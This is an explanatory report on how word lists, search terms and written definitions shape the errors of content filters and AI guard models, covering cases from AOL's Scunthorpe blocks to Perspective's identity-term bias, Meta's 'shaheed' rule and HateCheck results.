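# How Hand-Written Harm Vocabularies Shape What AI Classifiers Block and Miss

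## What a harm vocabulary is and how errors are counted

A harm vocabulary is the set of words, category names or written definitions that people give an automatic filter so that it can recognise harmful content. Social platforms run these filters on posts, comments and profiles, and AI companies run them on users' chatbot prompts and the chatbots' replies. The filters block some harmless text and let some harmful text through, and many of these mistakes come from the vocabulary.

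A case from July 2021 shows both kinds of error, blocking harmless text and missing harmful text. Ziggi Tyler, a video creator, was updating his profile on TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which matches creators with sponsors. Smith (2021) reported in *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat* that the service refused "I am a Black man" and accepted "supporting white supremacy". It also accepted "I am a neo nazi", according to TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021). TikTok said that its filter looked for phrases typical of hate speech and that the company had wrongly set it to ignore word order. The filter had paired "Black" with "die", which it found inside "audience", a word that Gizmodo located elsewhere in Tyler's profile. TikTok did not explain why the other phrases passed, but most likely nobody had written an entry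 that covered them.

### Three routes into a filter

A vocabulary can enter a filter as words to match, as search terms that select training data, or as descriptions that a model reads.

The simplest method, matching, flags any text that contains a listed word. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested this method in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They took HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages, removed very common words such as "people", and flagged any sentence containing a remaining entry. Their English sentences came from HateCheck, a set of short hand-written test cases that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published to test hate speech filters. The filter flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences that resemble hate and missed 60.7% of the hateful sentences that contain no slur, swear word or explicit insult. When the common words were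 restored, misses fell to 45.7% and false alarms rose to 70.2%. The filter caught hateful sentences largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also set off the false alarms.

Search terms affect classifiers less visibly. Harmful posts are rare. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of no more than 3% of tweets. Collecting thousands of harmful examples from unfiltered posts would mean paying people to read a great deal of harmless text. So researchers often search for posts that contain listed words, have annotators label the results, and train on the labels. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares six datasets and describes how each was collected. One team searched for common slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. Another began with Hatebase,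 a lexicon of hate terms, and only about 17% of the tweets in its dataset are neither hateful nor offensive. A classifier trained on those tweets is never given the lexicon itself, but it has little chance to learn how people use the listed words harmlessly. Its training data also contains few examples of hate that avoids those words.

Language models can also classify text using the definition itself. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, includes a prompt for labeling a tweet using definitions of hate, abuse and neutral language. (Longer texts of this kind, with rules and exceptions, are written policies.) Such definitions can still depend on whether certain words appear. Under *AfriHate*'s definition, neutral language "does not contain any bad language", so a model that followed it literally could not label a friendly message neutral if it contained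 one swear word.

In practice, developers combine these routes. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the guard model Qwen3Guard to classify prompts and answers as safe or harmful using written categories (Qwen, 2025). To make training prompts, the team listed keywords for each category, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives, and had language models write prompts around them. To keep the model from treating "make" as a sign of harm, the team also added harmless prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a cake" alongside "How to make a bomb".

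### Counting the errors

Let TP be the number of harmful posts that a filter flags and FN the number of harmful posts it lets through. Let FP be the number of harmless posts it flags and TN the number of harmless posts it lets through. Then:

- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the filter flags
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful posts that it lets through
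- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are right

Most trained classifiers output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a post is flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes how customers use the scores. Some sites delete everything above the threshold, while others send borderline posts to a human moderator.

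Guard models that answer in words effectively have a threshold too. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat controversial content. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest version flagged 41.3% of the harmless English look-alikes when only "unsafe" counted as a flag. When "controversial" counted as well, it flagged between 78% and 85% of the look-alikes in ten of the eleven languages, including English.

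If 200 of 10,000 posts are harmful and a filter catches 160 of the 200, its false negative rate is 20%. How useful its flags are depends on how many of the 9,800 harmless posts it also flags.

| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 490 | 980 |
| All flags | 650 | 1,140 |
| Precision | 24.6% | 14.0% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, a quarter of the filter's flags are correct, and at 10%, one in seven is. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. Test sets usually hide this effect. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, balanced theirs so that half the items were hateful. On a balanced set of 10,000 items, the same filter would have a precision of 94% at the lower rate and 89% at the higher, so doubling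 the false positive rate would seem to matter little.

The two columns can also stand for two groups of speakers who post equally often and are equally likely to post something harmful. The second group has one harmless post in ten flagged, compared with one in twenty for the first. If errors fell independently, someone who wrote twenty harmless posts would have a 36% chance of getting all of them through in the first group and a 12% chance in the second. Errors don't fall independently, though, and a person who habitually uses a word that the filter tends to flag will have far more harmless posts flagged than the group's average. The filter catches 160 harmful posts in each column, so the second group's extra false positives don't come with any more harmful posts caught. The difference barely shows in the overall false positive rate, which is 5.5% if the second group writes a tenth of the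 harmless posts.

Raising the threshold for the second group would cut its false flags, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that it would also leave those speakers less protected from abuse. The false-flag rate and the miss rate are therefore of little use without each other. For example, their HurtLex filter flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences because the test sentences were in Latin script and the lexicon was not, and it also missed all of the implicit hate.

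A false positive rate also depends on which harmless items the test includes. The 52.7% for HurtLex comes from harmless sentences written to resemble hate, and the rate on ordinary posts would presumably be far lower. The harder sentences measure the risk to people whose everyday speech happens to resemble hate.

### The speech that filters get wrong

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among Black Americans and often a marker of cultural identity. Toxicity classifiers have flagged even inoffensive greetings written in AAE.

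Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Garg and colleagues apply the phrase to slurs, whereas Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, separate descriptive mentions from words that may be offensive. This separation is worth keeping because the two can have different error rates. A standard classifier that they trained on tweets wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless tweets with a descriptive mention of a minority, 65% of those with a swear word, and 86% of those with a slur or other possibly offensive group name. Their other scores imply that the 86% figure is based on at most 14 harmless tweets.

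A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use themselves, out of pride or closeness. HateCheck includes "We fought hard for queer rights" as a harmless case and "That's only natural for a queer like you" as a hateful one. Röttger and colleagues tested four systems, two of them commercial, and these classified between 18.5% and 39.5% of the reclaimed uses correctly.

Counterspeech quotes or answers hateful speech to oppose it. A word list can only match words, and a sentence that repeats an insult against a group and then calls it deeply hurtful contains every word of the insult.

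Implicit hate is hateful content with no slur or swear word in it. One HateCheck template adds "belong in a zoo" to the name of a group. Other cases use stereotypes, sarcasm or metaphor, and some don't name the group.

### Toxicity, hate speech and "unsafe"

All these rates depend on what counts as harmful, and filters define that differently. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, looks for toxicity, meaning comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they may drive people out of a discussion. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. The usual target of guard models is "unsafe" content, a broader and more mixed category. Qwen's categories include violence, personal data, self-harm and copyright violation, and hate speech is one of many items under "Unethical Acts". Llama Guard, Meta's guard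 model, has 14 categories, including hate, defamation and specialised financial, medical or legal advice, as listed in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026).

"You make me sick", said to one person, is toxic but not hate speech. Flagging it counts as a correct detection on a toxicity test and a false positive on HateCheck. A request to reproduce a copyrighted novel is unsafe under Qwen's list but neither toxic nor hateful.

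Tests for the same label may use different definitions of it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 23 report no definition, 71 borrow one and 41 state their own. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most of the public datasets are incompatible for this reason. The choice of dataset can greatly change a classifier's measured error rates. Hartmann and colleagues measured a false positive rate for Perspective of 1.2% on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implicit hate, and 42.3% on HateXplain, a set of short explicit posts. Its false negative rates were 75.4% and 20.6%, respectively. These gaps can't be attributed to definitions alone because the texts also differ, but they do mean that a service like Perspective has no single false positive rate.

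Qwen reports scores for the same texts with "controversial" content counted either as unsafe or as safe. The scores are F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 if controversial content counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the safe reading scores higher, at 81.3 against 68.8. The headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever reading scores better on each benchmark, which an operator cannot do with live traffic. Under either reading alone, the average over the seven benchmarks is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that Qwen reports for PolyGuard, a competing model.

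Error counts also depend on a benchmark's labels, which can be wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of several safety benchmarks that changed labels where they contradicted the policy its developers were applying. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of cases in which its guard model disagreed with a benchmark. The reviewers judged that 77% of the model's apparent false negatives were harmless texts with the wrong label. They had developed the model themselves, so the figure deserves some discount. Even if the true share were much smaller, a published false negative rate would overstate how often the filter misses harmful text.

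A missing category biases the count the other way, because a harm that nobody wrote down is never counted. Egal and Taskin could reliably code 144 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, and none of these covers a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. If a filter misses such a message, the miss isn't counted as a false negative.

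## Word lists as filters, from the 1990s

In April 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not open accounts with AOL, an American internet provider that had just entered the British market. AOL's sign-up software rejected the town's name because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. Customer support told one user that, for AOL's purposes, the town was now called "Sconthorpe", according to Vice's *internet filters tried to get us to stop swearing*. Blocking harmless text because it happens to contain an offensive string of letters has since been known as the Scunthorpe problem.

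### What counts as a match

A word-list filter usually converts a text to lower case and compares it with every entry on the list. If it finds a match, it blocks the text, masks the word or alerts a moderator. Many of its errors depend on how it compares the text with the entries.

Substring matching looks for a listed word anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. This is useful for web addresses and hashtags, which have no spaces, and it catches compound insults that nobody thought to list. But it also blocks harmless names that happen to contain a listed word, such as Scunthorpe. Network Solutions, the company that registered .com addresses in the 1990s, rejected any name containing "shit" until growers of shiitake mushrooms complained, according to The Register's *Web name registrar bans lewd language* (1999). The problem persists. In October 2026 the game publisher Chaosium said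 it was renaming the fictional god Shub-Niggurath "Shub-Gorath", largely because automatic filters kept finding a racial slur in the name.

Whole-word matching splits the text at spaces and punctuation and compares each complete word with the list. The free program described in LeoProfanity's *Profanity filter, based on Shutterstock dictionary* flags "boob" but passes "classic", which a substring filter might block because it contains "ass". A whole-word filter misses plurals and compounds unless someone lists them too, and it can't distinguish between two senses of the same word. In late 1995 AOL banned "breast", then relented after several days of protest by breast cancer patients, according to the American Civil Liberties Union bulletin *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995). In 2006 a filter blocked a Manchester man's emails to his local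 council about a planning application because they contained the word "erection".

Stem matching strips word endings before comparing, so one entry covers several forms of a word. But the Porter stemmer, a standard program for English, also reduces the surname "Cummings" to "cum". In May 2020, Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of the site's trending topics for days while he dominated the news. Misspellings such as "#cummnings" trended instead, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. These also contain "cum", so Twitter was probably matching a longer form, such as "cumming".

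The usual repair is a list of exceptions. Most systems have dealt with Scunthorpe this way, according to The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*, but Facebook still stopped a band from paying to promote a post about its upcoming show there. Exceptions tend to cover only words someone has already complained about. They also can't help when a harmless word and a harmful one are spelled the same. In 2011 a council filter in Dudley flagged a councillor's email that mentioned faggots, a local meatball dish. Exempting the word would have let the anti-gay slur through too.

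Respelling a word to remove an obscenity in one language can introduce one in another. A reader of RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter about computer failures, pointed out that "Sconthorpe" contains the French equivalent of the English obscenity AOL had removed.

### Who writes the lists

AOL never published its list, and the company's manual decisions were not much easier to predict. In 1995 a manager cut many titles from the online catalogue of a gay video shop and told the owner there were no written standards. The manager removed "Black Dudes" but kept "Blond Lovers". The ACLU's table of surviving titles includes "Nights in Black Leather", "Boys from New Jersey" and "ABC's of Sex", even though the ACLU wrote that AOL cut every title containing certain words, among them "black", "boys" and "sex".

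Later lists were often public and had many contributors. Hatebase, which researchers have used widely, relied on internet users to report words and phrases they considered hate speech. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) compared six popular lists, including Hatebase, which then had 1,565 entries. One was "India", which almost everyone uses only as the name of the country. The six lists had more than 16,000 entries in total, and 749 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, words from other languages and words that were too general.

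The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" began at Shutterstock, a stock image company, where staff used it to keep embarrassing words out of search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* calls the choice of words subjective and gives the company's test: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, because users can still type a wrongly listed word themselves, but it is a poor way to judge whether a text is harmful. The list was free for anyone to copy, so others put it to new uses. LeoProfanity masks the listed words in users' text, and AI developers later used the list to discard web pages from training data.

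### How often a match is hate speech

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of what a word list catches. They searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, which led them to 33,458 users, and collected 85.4 million tweets from those users' timelines. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The workers' instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to degrade, humiliate or insult its members, and added that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hate speech.

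The coders labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech by majority vote, and 76% offensive language. They agreed unanimously on hate speech for 1.3%. Some of the tweets they judged to be neither were in the sample only because they contained words such as "bird" and "charlie", which Hatebase lists.

On these tweets, the list had a precision of about 5% as a filter for hate speech and about 81% as a filter for anything hateful or offensive. It might be good enough for keeping swearing off a children's site, but an operator who used it to ban users for hate speech would mostly ban the wrong people. Much of the offensive language came from rap lyrics or everyday conversation.

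The 5% figure depends on how the tweets were labeled as well as on Hatebase. An earlier Twitter study had classed 11.6% of its tweets as hateful, and Davidson and colleagues thought their own stricter criteria explained the difference. Some of their labels were also wrong. For example, coders labeled a tweet calling for a boycott over a sports team's racist name as hate speech, apparently because it repeated the name. Still, correcting such mistakes could not plausibly make hate speech a majority of the matches.

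The team then trained a classifier on the labels. It reached a precision of 44% for hate speech, far better than the list, but missed 39% of the tweets that coders had called hateful. It also made errors that look much like the Scunthorpe problem. Wong (2024) recounts in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media* that the classifier flagged some tweets from New Zealand containing "bugger", "digger" and "stagger". As a result, rural areas appeared to have more hate speech and offensive language than the national average.

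### What lists miss

Every tweet in the Davidson sample contained a listed term, so the study could not measure how much hate speech the list would miss. The list would probably miss a lot, for several reasons.

One weakness of word lists is that slang changes. New insults appear after a list is compiled, and some target groups that the compilers never considered. Ali and colleagues tested the Davidson team's models on another collection of tweets and saw accuracy fall from 90% to 76%, which they attributed to changes in language. This is weak evidence, because the second collection dates from 2016 and 2017 and was hardly newer than the first. The researchers had also merged its "hateful" and "abusive" labels into one category, so they were testing the models on a task they weren't built for.

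A filter that looks for exact matches misses a word if one letter differs, which is why "Sconthorpe" got past AOL's filter. People change letters on purpose to evade filters, and an operator who adds each variant by hand will always be behind them.

Coded terms are harder to filter because the replacement is an ordinary word. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign to replace slurs with the names of technology companies. Adding those names to a word list would have blocked every post that mentioned the companies.

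People can express implicit hate without coded words. One user in the Davidson sample tweeted that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. The trained classifier labelled the tweet neither hateful nor offensive. A word list could catch it only by including words that also appear in many harmless tweets, the trade-off that Sabadin and colleagues encountered with HurtLex.

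### Meta and the word "shaheed"

Single words still matter on the largest platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designates certain organisations and people as dangerous, including terrorist groups. For years it treated the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise when a post applied it to a designated person, and removed the post. It did not ban the word by itself or when applied to anyone else, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024). Even so, Meta thought "shaheed" had probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

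"Shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", and extremists use it to glorify people who died committing violence. Others use it for someone who died in an accident, in a natural disaster or while serving their country, and in some Muslim communities it is a personal name. Meta's policy made exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but the company did not apply them to "shaheed". A news report that used the word for a designated person therefore broke the rule, regardless of the rest of its content.

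Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it referred the question to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation independently. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban and remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: an image of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an event that Meta had designated. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would apply.

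Meta had proposed six signals, including military language. It doubted that moderators could apply the exceptions consistently at scale, and said that neutral discussion may be hard to recognise when, for example, a post uses the word beside a photo of the designated person holding a weapon. The company tested the Board's version on a sample of real posts, found that three signals caught the most potentially harmful content, and agreed in July 2024 to adopt the change in full.

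Afterwards the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). This suggests the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, but it doesn't show how much of that speech was harmless. News events, including the war in Gaza, may also have changed how often people used the word. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, had given Meta's critics a reason for caution. Its *Shaheed* describes a review of 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and that the group had flagged as very likely antisemitic. Posts chosen this way can show that harmful uses exist, but not how common they are.

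The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes the old ban as covering the word "in proximity to" a designated name. Software can check for that fairly easily, but the new rule requires a person or a model to work out how the post uses the word.

### A list that updates itself

Another response is to keep the list and automate its upkeep. Ali and colleagues started from their 749 words and used word embeddings, which represent each word as a string of numbers and give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The system searched a collection of tweets for words whose numbers closely resembled those of a listed word and proposed them as new entries. People checked every proposal and rejected 36%. The largest version of the list had 1,433 entries.

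A bad entry on the starting list can lead the system to propose more bad entries. If the researchers had left "India" on the list, the system would have proposed the names of other countries, because people use country names in similar sentences.

The second step combines the list with BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context. For every post, the system records which listed words are present and passes this record to the classifier along with BERT's representation of the text. A listed word is now evidence and no longer determines the classification by itself.

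Adding a list usually raised accuracy, but updating the list added little. On HateCheck, one of the six models scored 81% without a list, 92% with the original 749 words and 93% with the expanded list. On the Davidson tweets, the same model scored 89% with the original words but 83% with the expanded list, although another model improved slightly. The HateCheck result is also not fully independent, because the researchers had used HateCheck to choose which general words to remove from their list.

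They then ran the system on 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663, and an existing moderation service flagged 678. The service did not flag 65 of the system's 663, and most of those 65 contained newly listed words such as "sigma", "karen" and "thot". The researchers counted these as successes, but their examples include "typical sigma behavior" and a tweet whose writer calls herself "your local thot". It is hard to see either as hate speech.

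### Why lists survive

A word list needs no labelled data or model, and a computer can check a post against thousands of entries almost instantly. This makes lists attractive to small sites with volunteer moderators. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports such moderators, still points them to word lists, including Shutterstock's, for screening usernames, restricting posts or flagging posts for human review. It also warns about unintended consequences.

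Lists are also easy to inspect and correct. A moderator can tell a user exactly which word triggered the filter. Removing an entry from LeoProfanity takes a single command, whereas retraining a classifier to fix one error may create others. But much of this advantage disappears when the operator keeps the list secret. SMEX, a digital rights group, complained in its reply to the "shaheed" decision that Meta still refused to disclose which terms it bans outright.

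Even an easy correction can take years. AOL restored "breast" within days of the protests, but Meta agreed to change its rule on "shaheed" only four years after starting an internal review. Meta's decision was harder because some uses of the word do glorify killing, but in both cases the people affected had to wait for the company to act.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that anyone who must use a list choose a short, precise one over a long one that catches more, and they published a reduced version of Hatebase. How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a match. They found that 5% of the full list's matches contained hate speech, so for each post that did, a moderator reviewing every match would read 19 that didn't, and a filter deleting every match would remove those 19 as well.

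## Identity terms: flagged when mentioned, missed when absent, 2017 to 2022

A trained classifier can learn to treat particular words as signs of harm without a word list, including words that nobody would have put on one. Researchers at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, found that early versions of their toxicity classifier gave a high score to "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the error to the training data, which was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

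### How a group's name becomes a sign of harm

Suppose that 9.6% of comments are toxic, which was the share in the team's test set. Then 10,000 comments include 960 toxic ones, and "gay" appears in:

- 50 comments in all (0.5% of 10,000)
- 29 toxic comments (3% of 960)
- 21 harmless comments (the remainder)

Therefore, 58% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, six times the average rate. A classifier using only this word would make the fewest mistakes by labeling all 50 comments toxic.

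A real classifier processes the whole comment. During training, software compares the model's scores with the human labels and adjusts the model to reduce the differences. Toxic comments containing "gay" raise the word's contribution to the score, and harmless ones lower it. The Wikipedia data had too few harmless examples for the model to learn when the word was harmless. The other words in "I am a gay man" have little effect on the score, so "gay" largely determines it. The sentence's length may also have raised its score, since toxic comments in the data tended to be short.

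The same calculation for other words gives very different results:

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

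The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is approximate. Still, it is clear enough that the more often commenters attacked a group, the more classifiers treated its name as a sign of harm, even when its members used it about themselves.

### Adding harmless examples

To correct this, the team added harmless text containing the affected words. They listed 51 identity terms, picked those with the most lopsided counts, and added text until comments with each of these terms were toxic no more often than comments in general. In the example above, "gay" would need about 250 more harmless comments. Real comments like these were hard to find, so the team used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless.

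To test the result, they put identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". This produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences differ only in the term, so an unbiased classifier should make errors at the same rate for every term. The team measured departures from this ideal with a sum over all terms *t*:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*t*|

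Here FPR is the false positive rate on all template sentences and FPR*t* is the rate on sentences with term *t*. The added passages cut the sum by 29% and the equivalent sum for false negatives by 16%. A control model trained with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages did not improve, so the gain came from the choice of words, not from more data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

False positive rates still varied between terms afterwards. The method also depended on a hand-written list of words to protect, so a group not on it would get no extra examples.

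### How Perspective learned toxicity

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after working with Wikimedia on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. Jigsaw's *Research* describes two sets of labelled comments. One contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia, which 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity. The other contains about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Raters labelled the Civil Comments data "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic".

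Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. But the rating instructions accepted either condition, so a rater could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone.

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for five other attributes: severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, so a toxicity score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such comments on a given site are toxic. Even if the scores were exactly right for that set, only about 20% of comments scoring 0.7 would be toxic on a site where 9.6% of all comments were.

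### Comparing scores without a threshold

Perspective's customers choose their own thresholds, and a bias obvious at one threshold may disappear at another. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures that need no threshold. These measures replaced an earlier one by the same team that had proved unreliable when some groups had a higher share of toxic comments than others.

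Three of the new measures build on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen harmful one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Let *s* be the score, "group" the comments that mention a given identity, and "background" all the others. Then:

- Subgroup AUC = P(*s*(harmless, group) < *s*(harmful, group))
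- BPSN AUC = P(*s*(harmless, group) < *s*(harmful, background))
- BNSP AUC = P(*s*(harmless, background) < *s*(harmful, group))

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means harmful. A low BPSN value suggests false positives for the group, and a low BNSP value suggests false negatives.

For example, suppose a classifier gives two harmless comments about gay people scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and two harmful ones 0.8 and 0.9. Among the background comments, two harmless ones get 0.1 and 0.2, and two harmful ones get 0.5 and 0.7. Subgroup AUC is 1, because the classifier ranks the comments about gay people perfectly. But BPSN AUC is only 0.75, because in one of the four pairs, a harmless comment about gay people (0.6) outscores a harmful background comment (0.5). Any threshold low enough to catch that harmful comment also flags the harmless one.

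The other two measures are average equality gaps, which can reveal a shift in scores even when every pair is in the right order. For harmless comments:

negative average equality gap = ½ − P(*s*(harmless, background) > *s*(harmless, group))

A gap of 0 means that neither set tends to score higher. At +0.5, the maximum, every harmless comment about the group scores higher than every harmless background comment, as in the example. The positive gap is calculated the same way, using harmful comments.

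Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The first model had therefore rated a harmless sentence with "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. The negative gap for "gay" barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with the word still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences, although fewer of them outscored toxic ones.

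Both models showed more bias on real comments than on the templates. The team tested them on 450,000 Civil Comments posts, which raters had marked for the identities they mentioned. The sixth model did better than the first on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the examples, but the two differed much less across comments of all lengths. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no examples for those groups.

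### Words that the first lists left out

Disability terms also raised toxicity scores. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found that Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

Such short sentences probably overstate the effect on ordinary text. The researchers also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each of 56 phrases for people with and without disabilities. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend raised the score by only 0.007 on average, though phrases for some kinds of disability had a larger effect. Phrases that the guidelines discourage, such as "an insane person", raised the score by 0.057.

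The training data probably explains this too. In the Civil Comments data, comments that mentioned mental illness often discussed guns, homelessness or drugs, and 21% of them were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Each of the other disability categories had fewer than 100 comments, which is very few for a model to learn from. Disability bias outlasted these early models, and *Automated Ableism* (2023) found it in widely used toxicity and sentiment classifiers.

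In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) looked for words that earlier researchers had not thought to test. They searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective rated as toxic. They then put the words into 33 template sentences and recorded how the scores changed.

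Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. A sentence with a common Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. At a threshold of 0.5, an operator would flag "You are a Tamilian!", which only names someone's origin, and miss the Hindi abuse.

The researchers also asked 25 people in each country to rate words for offensiveness. Indian raters saw no significant difference between words that raised Perspective's scores, such as "muslim" and "hindu", and words that had little effect. But Nigerian raters found the score-raising words more offensive than the researchers had expected, so outsiders cannot always tell which of a model's reactions are mistakes.

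### HateCheck and the limits of repairing single words

Röttger and colleagues decided what HateCheck should test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. The published set has 3,728 short cases in 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, including threats, slurs, dehumanising descriptions and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless contrasts, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

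They ran the tests in December 2020 and January 2021 on Perspective's identity attack score, a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT. One BERT version was trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected using Hatebase terms. The table gives the share of cases that three of the systems classified correctly.

| Cases | BERT trained on Davidson tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
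|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Praise of a group | 21.7% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja's good results on harmless cases are misleading because it missed 91% of the hateful ones. Perspective caught most of the hate and handled most neutral mentions correctly, so a group's name alone usually no longer triggered it. A group's name near "deserves to die" or "scum" nearly always did, even when the rest of the sentence reversed the meaning. This is surface-cue matching, in which a system flags words that resemble a violation whether or not there is one. Adding harmless sentences about a group to the training data does little to improve how a classifier handles negation or quotation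 unless some of those sentences contain them. The researchers suggested adding such cases.

The choice of training data also affected which groups a classifier protected. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% of the time for each of the other groups. The second BERT model, which had the same design but was trained on different tweets, did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. Most of these sentences are hateful, so the low figures mainly reflect missed abuse.

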